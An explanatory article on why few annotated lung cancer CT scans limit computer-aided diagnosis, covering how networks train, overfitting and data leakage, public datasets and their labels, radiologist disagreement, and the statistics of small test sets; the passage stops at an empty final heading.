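# Why few annotated lung cancer images limit computer-aided diagnosis

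## How a lung CAD system learns from labelled scans

Computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) of lung cancer uses software to help doctors read chest images, most often computed tomography (CT) scans. A CT scanner X-rays the body from many angles and produces a stack of thin cross-sections, called slices. Most current CAD systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers using scans that experts have already labelled. Labelled scans are scarce, especially those with a confirmed cancer, which limits both how well a system performs and how well anyone can measure its performance.

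A long-term smoker's screening scan might have 300 slices of 512 by 512 picture elements, about 79 million elements in all. If the elements are 0.7 mm wide and the slices 1 mm apart, a nodule (a roughly round spot in the lung) 8 mm across fills about 550 of those elements and appears on about eight slices. The radiologist has to notice it and then judge whether it is cancer. Most nodules are benign. *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules* reports that in SUMMIT, a British screening study, solid nodules proved malignant in 228 of the 5,929 participants who had them, or 3.85%. Larger nodules are more likely to be cancer. *Surveillance of the Remaining Nodules after Resection of the Dominant Lung Adenocarcinoma* reproduces an early version of Lung-RADS, the American grading scheme for screening scans, which gives a solid nodule of 8 to 15 mm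 a 5–15% chance of being cancer and recommends another scan after three months.

### Detection and diagnosis

Detection software searches the whole scan and returns a list of suspicious positions, each with a score. Diagnosis software starts from a spot that a person or a program has already found and scores how likely it is to be cancer. Developers often build these two parts separately and on different data. *The Development of an Intelligent Agent* describes a lung system built this way.

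A detector also needs different labels, which give the coordinates and diameter of each nodule or a box around it. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers of LUNA16, a detection contest, prepared such labels. Four radiologists had read each of 888 public scans, and the organisers kept the 1,186 nodules of 3 mm or more that at least three of the four had marked, but these labels don't show whether a nodule was cancer.

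A diagnosis system needs to know whether each nodule was benign or malignant, and the evidence for that outcome (the reference standard) ideally comes from outside the image. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* reports that in LUNA25, a later contest about malignancy, pathologists had confirmed the cancers under the microscope, while the benign nodules had stayed stable over a median follow-up of at least six years. A radiologist can mark a nodule's position while viewing the scan, but its outcome may take years to learn. Some datasets instead use radiologists' opinions of malignancy, which are quicker to collect but can be wrong. A few datasets label both position and outcome, including one from Duke University's hospitals that has boxes around the nodules as well as cancer outcomes, according to *Foundation model embeddings for quantitative tumor imaging biomarkers*.

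### The training loop

The usual network for images, the convolutional neural network, slides small grids of numbers across the image, and each grid responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a score between 0 and 1. The numbers in the grids and layers are the network's weights. They typically start as random values, so an untrained network's scores are meaningless.

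Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, set out the procedure that improves them. Suppose the 8 mm nodule turned out to be cancer, so that its label is 1, and the network gives it a score of 0.30. A loss function converts the gap into an error. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for a cancer (and of one minus the score for a benign nodule), which here gives −ln 0.30 = 1.20. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight *w*, how steeply the error *L* would rise if that weight rose, and each weight takes a small step the other way:

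$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size α is the learning rate. With a weight of 0.50, a slope of −2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.52. After all the weights have changed, the network might score the same nodule 0.35, for an error of 1.05. The process then repeats with the next cases.

The network trains on small batches. One LUNA16 entry that Setio and colleagues describe used batches of 64 candidate spots, drawing nodules and non-nodules with equal probability. Another trained for 240 epochs. An epoch usually means one pass through the training data, so a network may train on the same few hundred nodules many times.

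Older CAD systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand. One LUNA16 entry computed 15 measurements for each candidate, such as its radius and how spherical it was, and fed them to a small network with roughly 500 weights. A deep network learns its own features from the raw image, but it has millions of weights to set, so Yamashita and colleagues call it "far more data hungry".

### Overfitting, and why developers split their data

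If an irrelevant detail happens to appear with cancer in the training cases, using it lowers the error just as well as using a real sign of cancer, so this loop does not separate the two.

With few training scans, a system can easily learn to rely on a feature that has nothing to do with cancer. Imagine a training set of ten nodules, five of them cancers, and an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is as random as a coin toss, such as whether the nodule's centre falls on an even-numbered slice. The chance that this feature perfectly separates the cancers from the non-cancers (in either direction) is 2 in 1,024, or 1 in 512. But a network can use a great many features, and among 1,000 independent ones like this, about two will separate the training set perfectly by luck. A system that relies on one of them scores 100% on the ten training nodules and about 50% on new ones. With 40 training nodules,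 the chance for each feature drops to about 1 in 550 billion, so the problem practically disappears in this simplified example.

This is called overfitting. The system has learned accidental features of its training cases and is more accurate on them than on new cases. Its performance on new cases is called generalisation. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) report an example in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. They trained networks to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people, with equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%. With about 200 people in the dataset, one network scored 100% on the training data and 69% on people outside it. With 34 people in the dataset, it again scored 100% on the training data, but 57% on people outside it.

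Developers therefore divide their labelled cases. The training set drives the weight updates. A validation set, which plays no part in those updates, helps them choose among versions of the network and decide when to stop. The test set should come out once, at the end. It has to be separate from the validation set, because picking the version that did best on certain cases is itself a mild way of fitting to them. (In medicine "validation" often means the final test, as Yamashita and colleagues warn, and readers of this literature have to check which sense a paper intends.)

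*Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening* describes a nodule detector trained on 800 scans drawn at random from a public set of 888, with the other 88 kept for validation. On those 88 scans, the detector found 95% of the nodules with 0.78 false alarms per scan. These figures probably slightly overstate its accuracy, because the developers had tuned its settings on the same scans. They also tested it on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large American study that had supplied no training data.

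When cases are few, setting some aside for testing leaves even fewer for training. Cross-validation addresses this by using every case for both, in different rounds. The LUNA16 organisers divided their scans into ten parts, keeping each patient's scans in the same part. Contestants trained on nine parts, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The method is easy to get wrong. Setio and colleagues report that one team with excellent results had to withdraw after a bug in resetting the network's weights between rounds. Cross-validation also draws training and test cases from the same hospitals and scanners, so it cannot replace an external test on patients from a source that supplied no training data.

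### How to score a system

The basic measure of a detector is sensitivity, the share of real nodules it finds. In LUNA16, a mark counts as a hit if it lies within one radius of the nodule's centre, or 4 mm for a nodule 8 mm in diameter. A detector that hits 90 of 100 nodules has a sensitivity of 0.90.

Sensitivity alone is easy to inflate, because a program that marks everything misses nothing. The counterweight is the number of false positives per scan: 50 wrong marks over 100 scans make 0.5. Every mark has a score, and the user can choose how high a score must be before a mark appears. Lowering that threshold finds more nodules and raises more false alarms. The Competition Performance Metric (CPM) sums up this trade-off as the average of the sensitivities at seven set rates of false alarms. The best entry in the part of LUNA16 where contestants scored ready-made candidate spots, a system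 that combined the scores of three networks, had these results:

| False positives per scan | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.677 | 0.834 | 0.927 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The seven sensitivities add up to 6.357, so their average, the system's CPM, is 0.908. At one false alarm per scan, or 888 in total, the system found about 1,153 of the 1,186 nodules. Sensitivity levels off at 0.983 because the programs that proposed the candidates missed the remaining nodules.

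Researchers usually evaluate diagnosis systems by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of benign cases wrongly called cancer as the threshold changes. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case. Suppose three cancers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign nodules score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes twelve cancer-benign pairs. The first cancer outscores all four benign nodules, and each of the others outscores three, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. With only three cancers, a single patient can change the AUC substantially. If the last cancer had scored 0.15 instead of 0.4, the AUC would have been 8/12, or 0.67.

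Accuracy, the share of cases the system classifies correctly, is harder to interpret. If one nodule in ten is malignant, a program that calls every nodule benign is 90% accurate but misses every cancer.

### What counts as one example

An 8 mm nodule appears on about eight slices of a scan. A developer who trains a model on single slices could count these as eight examples, and could make forty by adding copies rotated by a few degrees. But all forty show the same nodule in the same person. The slices also share that person's anatomy and the scan's settings, so the model learns little from the eighth slice that it didn't learn from the first.

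Counting slices does the most harm when the developer also splits the data by slice, because images of the same patient then end up in both the training and test sets, a form of data leakage. *Are deep learning classification results obtained on CT scans fair and interpretable?* (Ashames, Demir and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on lung nodules. The researchers extracted 1,222 slice images from 161 nodules that radiologists had rated clearly benign or clearly suspicious. When they split the images at random, three networks reached 98–99% accuracy on the test images, but only 37–74% on images from 16 patients kept out of both sets. When they split by patient, test accuracy was only 69–74%, but it roughly held up on the 16 new patients, at 64–72%. Of the 127 images from the new patients, 93 showed nodules rated malignant, so calling every image malignant would have scored 73%. By that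 comparison, the networks had learned very little from the 161 nodules, despite their 98–99% accuracy on the randomly split test images.

Yagis and colleagues tested this further by randomly labelling about 200 people "Alzheimer's" or "healthy", so the labels had no pattern to learn. Their networks scored around 50%, the level expected by chance, when the data were split by person, but about 95% when slices from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The networks could match a test slice to training slices of the same brain and return that person's label.

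Splitting by patient is not always possible. *LungCNET* reports a score of 95% for a lung cancer classifier on a public set of 1,097 images from only 110 people, but acknowledges that the images were not split by patient because the public files do not link images to patients. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* reports that another group split the same collection by patient and got an accuracy of 81–83%. The two groups used different networks and measures, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much the score rose from having images of the same patients in both the training and test sets.

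Patients are a better unit than slices for measuring a dataset, but few patients in a screening dataset have cancer, so even the patient count overstates how many examples of cancer it contains. LUNA25's public training set has 6,163 nodules from 4,069 scans of 2,120 people. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* excluded the nodules without a usable outline, which left 5,508 benign nodules and only 539 malignant ones from which a network could learn what cancer looks like.

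Statisticians who build risk formulas from a handful of measurements have long counted this way, dividing the number of events, here cancers, by the number of quantities the formula has to estimate. In a worked example in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a formula with 19 such quantities needs at least 488 participants, of whom 91 have the outcome. The outcome in that example is common, at 18.5%. At SUMMIT's rate of 3.85%, it would take about 2,400 people with a solid nodule to yield 91 cancers. No such ratio carries over directly to a network with millions of weights, but it still takes more scans to collect the same number of cancers when cancer is rarer. Extra benign scans help a network learn to ignore blood vessels and scars, but they add no cancers to the training or test set. If the test set contains ten cancers, each one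 accounts for ten percentage points of sensitivity, however many benign scans are included.

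## How many labelled lung images exist, and why there are not more

The main public collections contain chest CT scans of about 30,000 people, but only about 1,200 proven lung cancers whose positions are marked. Most of the 30,000 took part in NLST, a trial that enrolled people at high risk of lung cancer at 33 American centres between 2002 and 2004. It offered half of them yearly CT scans. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public repository of scans from cancer research, holds the CT images of 26,254 participants. The trial's staff recorded who developed cancer and roughly where in the lung, but the public images came without marks around the nodules. The organisers of LUNA25 later added marks to 4,069 of the scans. *The LUNA25 Challenge*, their public record, lists 555 malignant and 5,608 benign nodules.

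LIDC-IDRI is older and much smaller. Seven American academic centres took its 1,018 scans from their own archives (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011, *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*). Two more recent collections come from routine screening. *Duke Lung Cancer Screening Dataset 2024* (DLCS, 2024) covers 1,613 scans from Duke University's hospitals. *LUCQUE* (Topalis, Lemaréchal and colleagues, November 2026) presents 1,678 scans from the screening programme in Québec.

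| Collection | Patients | Images | Nodules | Proven cancers | Labels | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,010 | 1,018 CT scans | 2,669 of 3 mm or more | Some of the 268 scans with a diagnosis | Outlines and ratings | Radiologists' opinion |
| LUNA16 (part of LIDC-IDRI) | 888 | 888 CT scans | 1,186 | No cancer labels | Positions and diameters | Agreement of at least three of four radiologists |
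| NLST | 26,254 | 73,116 CT examinations | No marks in the original release | More than 900 people | Cancer outcome for each person | Pathology and follow-up |
| LUNA25 (part of NLST) | 2,120 | 4,069 CT scans | 6,163 | 555 nodules | Positions and outcomes | Biopsy for cancers, follow-up for benign nodules |
| DLCS | 1,613 | 1,613 CT scans | 2,487 | 264 nodules | Boxes and outcomes | Outcome at Duke, with follow-up of varying length |
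| LUCQUE | 1,678 | 1,678 CT examinations | 1,776 | None yet | Outlines and Lung-RADS grades | One radiologist's opinion |
| LNDb (Portugal) | 294 | 294 CT scans | – | – | Nodule marks | Radiologists' opinion |
| JSRT (Japan) | 247 | 247 chest X-rays | 154 | Status recorded for each nodule | Nodule centres | CT, to confirm that a nodule was there |

(A dash means that no comparable count is available.)

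The rows cannot be summed, because LUNA16 and LUNA25 are selections from larger collections. The estimate of 1,200 located cancers combines three counts. Topalis and colleagues note that other research groups have drawn boxes around the cancers of more than 900 NLST participants diagnosed within a year of a scan. DLCS has 264 malignant nodules, according to *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026). Another 35 come from LUNGx, a contest set of 70 scans that *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* used for testing. The sum is rough because it mixes counts of people and nodules, but its order of magnitude is right.

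Many of the datasets released in 2025 and 2026 add new labels to scans of patients who were already in earlier datasets. LUNA25 is one example. Another, from August 2025, covers up to three yearly scans of 443 NLST participants, 208 of them with cancer. Combining these sets adds labels, but often for the same people, scanned on the same machines more than twenty years ago. LUCQUE adds new patients but does not yet include diagnoses.

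### From scans to proven cancers

*Annotating anatomy and pathology in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Krishnaswamy, Thiriveedhi and colleagues, 2026) reports 203,087 CT series in NLST, which are often described as separate scans. A series is one stack of images, and a scanner can compute several from the same examination, such as a sharper version and a smoother one. The series come from about 73,000 examinations of 26,254 people. About 900 of these people, or roughly 3.5%, have a located cancer.

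Fewer still have careful expert labels. Krishnaswamy and colleagues list three projects that marked lesions on NLST scans. For Sybil, a program that predicts lung cancer risk, two thoracic radiologists drew 9,280 boxes, one slice at a time, on scans from 581 people. The second project, NLSTseg, outlined 715 tumours and nodules in 605 people. In the third, 20 radiologists shared the scans of 501 people, with at least four reading each case. All three projects drew on the same trial, so their patients may overlap.

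Even LUNA25's 555 malignant nodules probably represent fewer than 555 cancers, because the set has nearly two scans per person and a nodule that appears on two yearly scans may be counted twice. Researchers also lose cases when they prepare the data. The version of LUNA25 in *NodMAISI* (2025) has 449 cancers among 5,899 nodules, compared with 539 in the study described in the previous section.

Dividing the cases by type leaves some very small groups. Of LUCQUE's 1,776 nodules, 1,661 are solid and 103 are non-solid, which look like a faint haze on CT. Only 12 are part-solid, with a dense core inside the haze, although part-solid nodules are especially likely to be cancer. Types of cancer are harder to study than types of nodule, because only a pathologist can tell many of them apart. NLST's public files include microscope images for 451 participants. One group that set out to provide CT scans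 labelled by cancer type collected 330 nodules from 95 patients.

### How often radiologists disagree

A count of nodules also depends on who decides what a nodule is. Armato and colleagues deliberately recorded this disagreement. Four of the twelve participating radiologists, each at a different centre, read each scan. Working alone, each marked three kinds of lesion: nodules from 3 to 30 mm across, nodules under 3 mm that were not clearly benign, and other abnormalities of at least 3 mm, such as scars. Each then reviewed the scan again alongside the other three radiologists' anonymous marks, and could keep, change or delete their own marks or add new ones, without having to reach agreement.

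The final readings included 7,371 lesions that at least one radiologist had called a nodule of any size. Of these, 2,669 were nodules of 3 mm or more according to at least one radiologist. All four agreed on that classification for only 928 of the 2,669 (35%), and only one radiologist made it for another 777.

Some of this disagreement is only about size, since a spot of about 3 mm can fall on either side of the limit. If a nodule mark of either size counts as agreement, all four radiologists agreed that 1,547 of the 2,669 lesions (58%) were nodules. For the other 42%, at least one radiologist thought the spot was not a nodule, or was too small and harmless to mark. Missed spots probably explain little of the remaining disagreement, because every radiologist had to inspect the nodules the others had marked.

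A developer therefore has to choose a rule before training starts. Requiring all four radiologists to agree gives 928 nodules, while accepting any one radiologist's judgement gives 2,669 from the same scans. The larger set includes many spots that most of the radiologists rejected. LUNA16's rule of three out of four is a compromise, and its total of 1,186 nodules also depends on the organisers' decision to leave out 130 of the scans.

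### Opinion, follow-up and biopsy

LIDC-IDRI's radiologists also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each nodule of 3 mm or more was to be malignant. They knew nothing about the patients and rated every nodule as if it belonged to a 60-year-old male smoker. Their scores therefore leave out much of what a doctor normally considers, such as the patient's real age, earlier cancers and older scans.

Researchers often turn these scores into two classes. *DCAI*, a study of nodule classification, kept nodules that at least three radiologists had marked and averaged their scores. It treated averages that rounded to 1 or 2 as benign and 4 or 5 as malignant, and discarded those that rounded to 3. That left 354 "benign" and 330 "malignant" nodules. The rule removes the nodules that radiologists found hardest to judge, where a second opinion from software would be most useful.

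A biopsy is stronger evidence than a radiologist's rating because a pathologist examines the cells, whereas a cancer and a harmless scar can look alike on CT. A network trained on ratings learns to imitate radiologists, including their mistakes. If the test labels are also ratings, repeating those mistakes raises the network's score.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction*, trained such a network on LIDC-IDRI ratings and tested it on 180 solid nodules that pathologists had diagnosed from tissue. It recognised 88 of the 90 cancers but also called 69 of the 90 benign nodules malignant, for an accuracy of 61%. The choice of test cases may partly explain the low accuracy. Doctors had presumably found these benign nodules suspicious enough to sample, so they were harder than average to classify, and the test patients came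 from a different source. But nearly all the errors were benign nodules called malignant, so biased ratings are also a plausible cause. The problem affects much of the field, since 40 of the 53 papers on predicting nodule malignancy that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used LIDC-IDRI.

Armato and colleagues obtained diagnoses from hospital records for 268 of the collection's 1,018 scans. According to the Cancer Imaging Archive, the evidence for a diagnosis could be a biopsy, surgery, two years without growth, or a lesion's progression or response to treatment. Armato and colleagues did not match the diagnoses to particular nodules on the scans, so if a patient with cancer has three nodules, a developer may not know which one was malignant.

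The most widely used collection in this field covers 1,010 patients, but later papers report diagnostic data for far fewer. *Multi-View Soft Attention-Based Model for the Classification of Lung Cancer-Associated Disabilities* counts 157. *3D multi-view convolutional neural networks for lung nodule classification* gives the same figure, but the study's software could extract the data for only 96 of them.

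Taking a biopsy of every nodule would mean putting a needle into the lungs of many healthy people, so most collections with outcome labels rely on tissue for the cancers and follow-up for the benign nodules. In the Danish Lung Cancer Screening Trial (DLCST), which supplied 533 nodules for a test described in *Designing UNICORN* (2026), pathologists confirmed the cancers, and the benign nodules came from people without lung cancer who had at least two years of further scans. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) also gives two years without growth as LUNA25's standard for benign nodules. This fits the median follow-up of at least six years mentioned earlier if two years was the minimum. Follow-up is good evidence but weaker than tissue, because some lung cancers grow slowly enough to look stable for two years.

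### Why the collections stay small

The most visible obstacle to labelling more images is the expert labour required. Four readers examined each of the 1,018 scans in LIDC-IDRI, in two sessions each, for a total of 8,144 sessions. Assuming, for illustration, that each session lasted ten minutes, the reading alone would have taken about 1,360 hours, or eight months of full-time work by a thoracic radiologist. Outlining is slow because the reader draws a new line on every slice. Four readers who outline the previous section's 8 mm nodule on all eight of its slices draw 32 outlines. Checking adds more work. Armato and colleagues found possible labelling errors in 449 scans and sent them back to the radiologists. The whole project took more than ten years, from the US National Cancer Institute's call for applications to the published description of the finished database.

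Some labelling methods need less work from radiologists. In *The Duke Lung Cancer Screening (DLCS) Dataset*, Wang, Tushar and colleagues (2025) describe using a detection program to propose nodules and accepting those that matched the written radiology report. A medical student and a radiologist marked others by hand. The team says this greatly reduced the radiologists' effort. The labels are somewhat less accurate as a result, but the team estimates from spot checks that their accuracy is above 90%.

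The second problem is the low rate of cancer in screening, which more reading time would not solve. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* reports that 48 of 5,485 people (0.9%) were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year of a first chest X-ray. At that rate, collecting 1,000 such cancers would require about 114,000 people. Cancer is more common among the nodules that researchers select for labelling, but still accounts for only 9.0% of them in LUNA25 and 10.6% in DLCS. The shortage also affects testing. For the LUNA25 contest, Peeters, Obreja and colleagues drew on three large European screening trials, with scans from 2004 to 2018, for a test set with 156 malignant nodules (*Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*).

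The time needed for follow-up is a separate obstacle, mainly for benign labels. LUCQUE's examinations run from June 2021 to November 2025, so its last participants cannot meet a two-year follow-up standard before November 2027. Requiring follow-up also shrinks a collection. When *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* excluded DLCS patients with less than a year of follow-up, the collection fell from 1,613 patients to 856 and from 2,487 nodules to 1,388, with 94 cancer cases. By the time a collection has long follow-up, its scanners are out of date. LIDC-IDRI's images all date from before 2011, and NLST's are probably older than most of those.

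Privacy rules limit who can use the scans that hospitals already have. LIDC-IDRI's centres removed identifying details to comply with American health privacy law, and the project anonymised the files again before release. In Québec, Topalis and colleagues could not obtain informed consent from the participants, so they needed a formal privacy risk assessment as well as approval from an ethics committee. Their project, LUCQUE, keeps the scans on its own computers. Outside researchers upload a program, and the platform runs it on the scans and returns only summary results. This protects patients and prevents developers from training on the test cases, but it adds nothing to the supply of training data. The Duke files are available to outsiders only on request. It is hard to say how many more scans such rules keep out of research, because hospitals do not publish how many they withhold.

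Incompatible file formats cause a smaller loss. Fedorov, Hancock and colleagues (2019), in *Standardized representation of the LIDC annotations using DICOM*, point out that LIDC-IDRI stores its labels in its own format, which general-purpose software cannot display or search. DICOM is the standard format for medical scans, but Sybil's boxes came in a custom text file, and NLSTseg's outlines came in a research format with no standard way to link them to the original images. Krishnaswamy and colleagues converted both to DICOM, but had to drop four of NLSTseg's 605 patients because of duplicate scan identifiers or mismatched lesion counts. That is less than 1%, so incompatible formats seem to waste researchers' time far more than they reduce the available data.

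### Plenty of scans, few labels

Lung images themselves are arguably not scarce. Hospitals produce chest CT scans every day, and NLST alone offers over 200,000 series for download. Krishnaswamy and colleagues used a program to outline organs and other anatomy in 126,051 NLST series from about 26,000 people, but the expert lesion labels they converted cover about 600 people in each set. If the shortage is of labels, the sensible response is to label more of the existing scans or to find training methods that need fewer labels.

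Thousands of scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) contain nodules whose positions nobody has marked in a public file. Paying radiologists to mark them would produce more training data for detectors without recruiting new patients.

Reading more NLST scans would add few cancers. Researchers have already located the tumours of more than 900 participants, and the scans of the other 25,000 would add mostly benign nodules. More proven cancers have to come from new patients, whom someone must then follow for years, or more quickly from hospital archives, where the outcome is already known. *Enrichment of the NLST and NSCLC-Radiomics computed tomography collections with AI-derived annotations* (2023) describes one such collection, NSCLC-Radiomics, whose 422 patients all came from one institution. But all of them had lung cancer, and a diagnosis system also needs benign nodules, preferably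 from the same hospital. If all the cancers come from one hospital and all the benign nodules from another, a network can score well in training by recognising the scanner.

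## What theory and simulation predict from small samples

Training a system on too few cases lowers its true accuracy, and testing it on too few can give a score well above or below that accuracy. The two effects are hard to separate with real scans because nobody knows the true accuracy. In a simulation, researchers define the population that the cases come from, so they can train a system on 50 cases, test it on a million, and see how much the shortage of training cases alone lowers accuracy.

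### How accuracy grows with the number of training cases

Much of this theory comes from CAD researchers at the University of Michigan and the US Food and Drug Administration. In *Effects of sample size on classifier design* (1997), Chan, Sahiner and colleagues drew training cases at random from two artificial populations, normal and abnormal. Each case was a short list of measurements, called features, with bell-shaped distributions. The team compared three classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes: a linear discriminant, a quadratic discriminant and a small neural network. A linear discriminant compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. A quadratic discriminant also uses squares and products of the features, so it can draw a curved boundary between the classes.

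Chan, Sahiner, Wagner and Petrick published a fuller version in 1999, *Classifier design for computer-aided diagnosis*, using 3 to 15 features and 20 to 800 training cases per class. They used four pairs of populations. In three pairs, the features had bell-shaped distributions, and the classes differed in their averages, their spread, or both. In the fourth, the two classes filled alternate squares of a checkerboard, so no straight boundary could separate them.

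In both studies, once the training set was large enough, the average AUC followed a simple rule. If *N* is the number of training cases per class, then approximately

$$\text{AUC}(N) = \text{AUC}_\infty - \frac{b}{N}$$

Here AUC∞ is the score the classifier would reach with unlimited training data, and *b* measures how much a shortage of training data lowers that score. A plot of AUC against 1/*N* is therefore a straight line.

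The 1/*N* comes from errors in the quantities a classifier estimates, such as the average diameter of a cancer. The typical error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Near the best possible boundary, the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the error, which makes it proportional to 1/*N*. Each extra quantity that the classifier has to estimate adds its own loss, so *b* is larger for complicated classifiers.

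The table applies the rule to two invented classifiers. The simple one has AUC∞ = 0.84 and *b* = 2, and the flexible one has AUC∞ = 0.88 and *b* = 8.

| Training cases per class | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the simple classifier | 0.820 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.838 | 0.840 |
| AUC of the flexible classifier | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.880 |

Each doubling of the training set halves the gap to the ceiling. The simple classifier is better below 150 cases per class, and the flexible one is better above that. The 1999 simulations showed a similar crossover. When the classes differed in spread, the quadratic discriminant beat the linear one with large training sets, but a simple classifier could be preferable with small ones. A developer who chooses a method by testing on 100 cases may therefore choose the wrong one for 1,000. *Predicting classifier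 performance with a small training set*, a study of CAD classifiers, gives the same warning about comparisons on small groups of patients.

The rule also gives an estimate of the ceiling. A straight line through the flexible classifier's scores at 100 and 200 cases gives 2 × 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.88 at 1/*N* = 0. But Chan and colleagues found that the range in which the line is straight depends on the classifier, the number of features and their distributions, so extrapolating from very few cases has no firm basis.

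### Why the training cases flatter a system

Wagner, Chan and colleagues (1997), in *Finite-sample effects and resampling plans*, compared two ways of scoring a classifier. Testing it on its own training cases gives a score that is too high because of overfitting, while scores on separate cases are, on average, below AUC∞. Both scores approach AUC∞ as *N* grows, with the gaps shrinking in proportion to 1/*N*. In the example above, the flexible classifier might score 0.96 on its training cases and 0.80 on new ones when trained on 100 cases per class, then 0.92 and 0.84 with 200 per class.

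A held-out score is an unbiased estimate of the tested classifier's performance, but it understates how well the classifier would perform if trained on more data. A developer with 200 cases per class who trains on half and tests on the other half will measure an AUC of about 0.80. Retraining the same classifier on all 200 cases per class would raise its true AUC to about 0.84, but would leave no cases to confirm the improvement.

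### Counting what a classifier has to estimate

For each class, a quadratic discriminant with *p* features must estimate *p* averages and *p*(*p* + 1)/2 numbers that describe how the features vary individually and together. That makes 10 + 55 = 65 estimates per class with 10 features, and 100 + 5,050 = 5,150 with 100 features. A tenfold increase in features therefore increases the number of estimates almost eightyfold.

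With 100 features and 100 or fewer cases in a class, the standard formula cannot be computed because it divides by zero. A few more cases make the calculation possible, but the result is very unstable. A linear discriminant reduces to only 101 numbers, a weight for each feature and a threshold, which is one reason it works better with small samples.

Lung studies often use many features. In radiomics, software computes measurements from each nodule's outline, such as its roughness and the variation in its brightness. *The Challenge of Choosing the Best Classification Method in Radiomic Analyses* used 168 features from CT images, for which a quadratic discriminant would have to estimate 14,364 numbers per class.

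A common response is to test the features one by one and keep those that differ between cancers and benign nodules. But a test at the usual 5% level wrongly finds a difference in about one useless feature out of 20, so a paper that tests 2,000 features would find about 100 "significant" ones even if all of them were useless.

On 20 cancers and 20 benign nodules, a feature unrelated to malignancy has an AUC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Among 2,000 independent such features, the best will usually reach an AUC of about 0.8 by chance. With 200 cancers and 200 benign nodules, the standard deviation falls to 0.03 and the best feature reaches only about 0.6.

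Cross-validation catches this error only if the developer selects the features again in every round, using only that round's training cases. If the developer first picks the ten best features on all 40 nodules and then cross-validates, each test nodule has already influenced the choice. The score will be too high even though the classifier never trained on the nodules used to test it.

### How far a small test set can miss

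Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed how to calculate the standard error of an AUC, meaning its typical deviation from one random set of test cases to another. For a test with *m* cancers, *n* benign nodules and an AUC of *A*, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

*Q*₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen cancers both score higher than a random benign nodule. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random cancer scores higher than two random benign nodules. The formula includes them because the *mn* pairs behind an AUC are not independent. For example, an unusually faint cancer may score lower than many of the benign nodules, which affects many pairs together. A convenient approximation is *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

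If a test on 59 cancers and 118 benign nodules gives an AUC of 0.82, then *Q*₁ is 0.695, *Q*₂ is 0.739 and *A*² is 0.672. The numerator is 0.148 + 1.306 + 7.781 = 9.234, and the denominator is 59 × 118 = 6,962. The standard error is the square root of their ratio, 0.036. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.75 to 0.89. The test is therefore too small to show whether the AUC is mediocre (0.75) or very good (0.89).

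Hanley and McNeil's example used one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 of whom had abnormal images. The AUC was 0.893. Its standard error was 0.032 by direct counting of the pairs, 0.030 by a more elaborate curve-fitting method, and 0.033 by the approximation for *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. The approximation is therefore accurate enough for data of this kind.

The same formula shows which additional cases help most. All the rows below assume an AUC of 0.82.

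| Cancers | Benign nodules | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 118 | 0.036 | 0.75–0.89 |
| 59 | 1,180 | 0.034 | 0.75–0.89 |
| 118 | 118 | 0.028 | 0.77–0.87 |
| 236 | 472 | 0.018 | 0.78–0.86 |

Increasing the number of benign nodules tenfold barely changes the interval, while doubling the number of cancers narrows it by about a quarter. Halving the interval takes about four times as many cases of both kinds. The LUNA25 contest's test set has 156 malignant nodules, so the uncertainty at this AUC would still be about ±0.04, however many benign nodules the set contained.

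These intervals are, if anything, too narrow for nodules, because the formula assumes independent cases. *Assessment Methodologies and Statistical Issues for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Lung Nodules* (Dodd, Wagner and colleagues, 2004) points out that the scores of nodules in the same person tend to be correlated. LUNA25's training set has 6,163 nodules, about 2.9 per person. If the scores within a person had a correlation of 0.3 (an assumption for illustration), the set would be equivalent to about 3,900 independent nodules after a standard correction.

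### Comparing two systems

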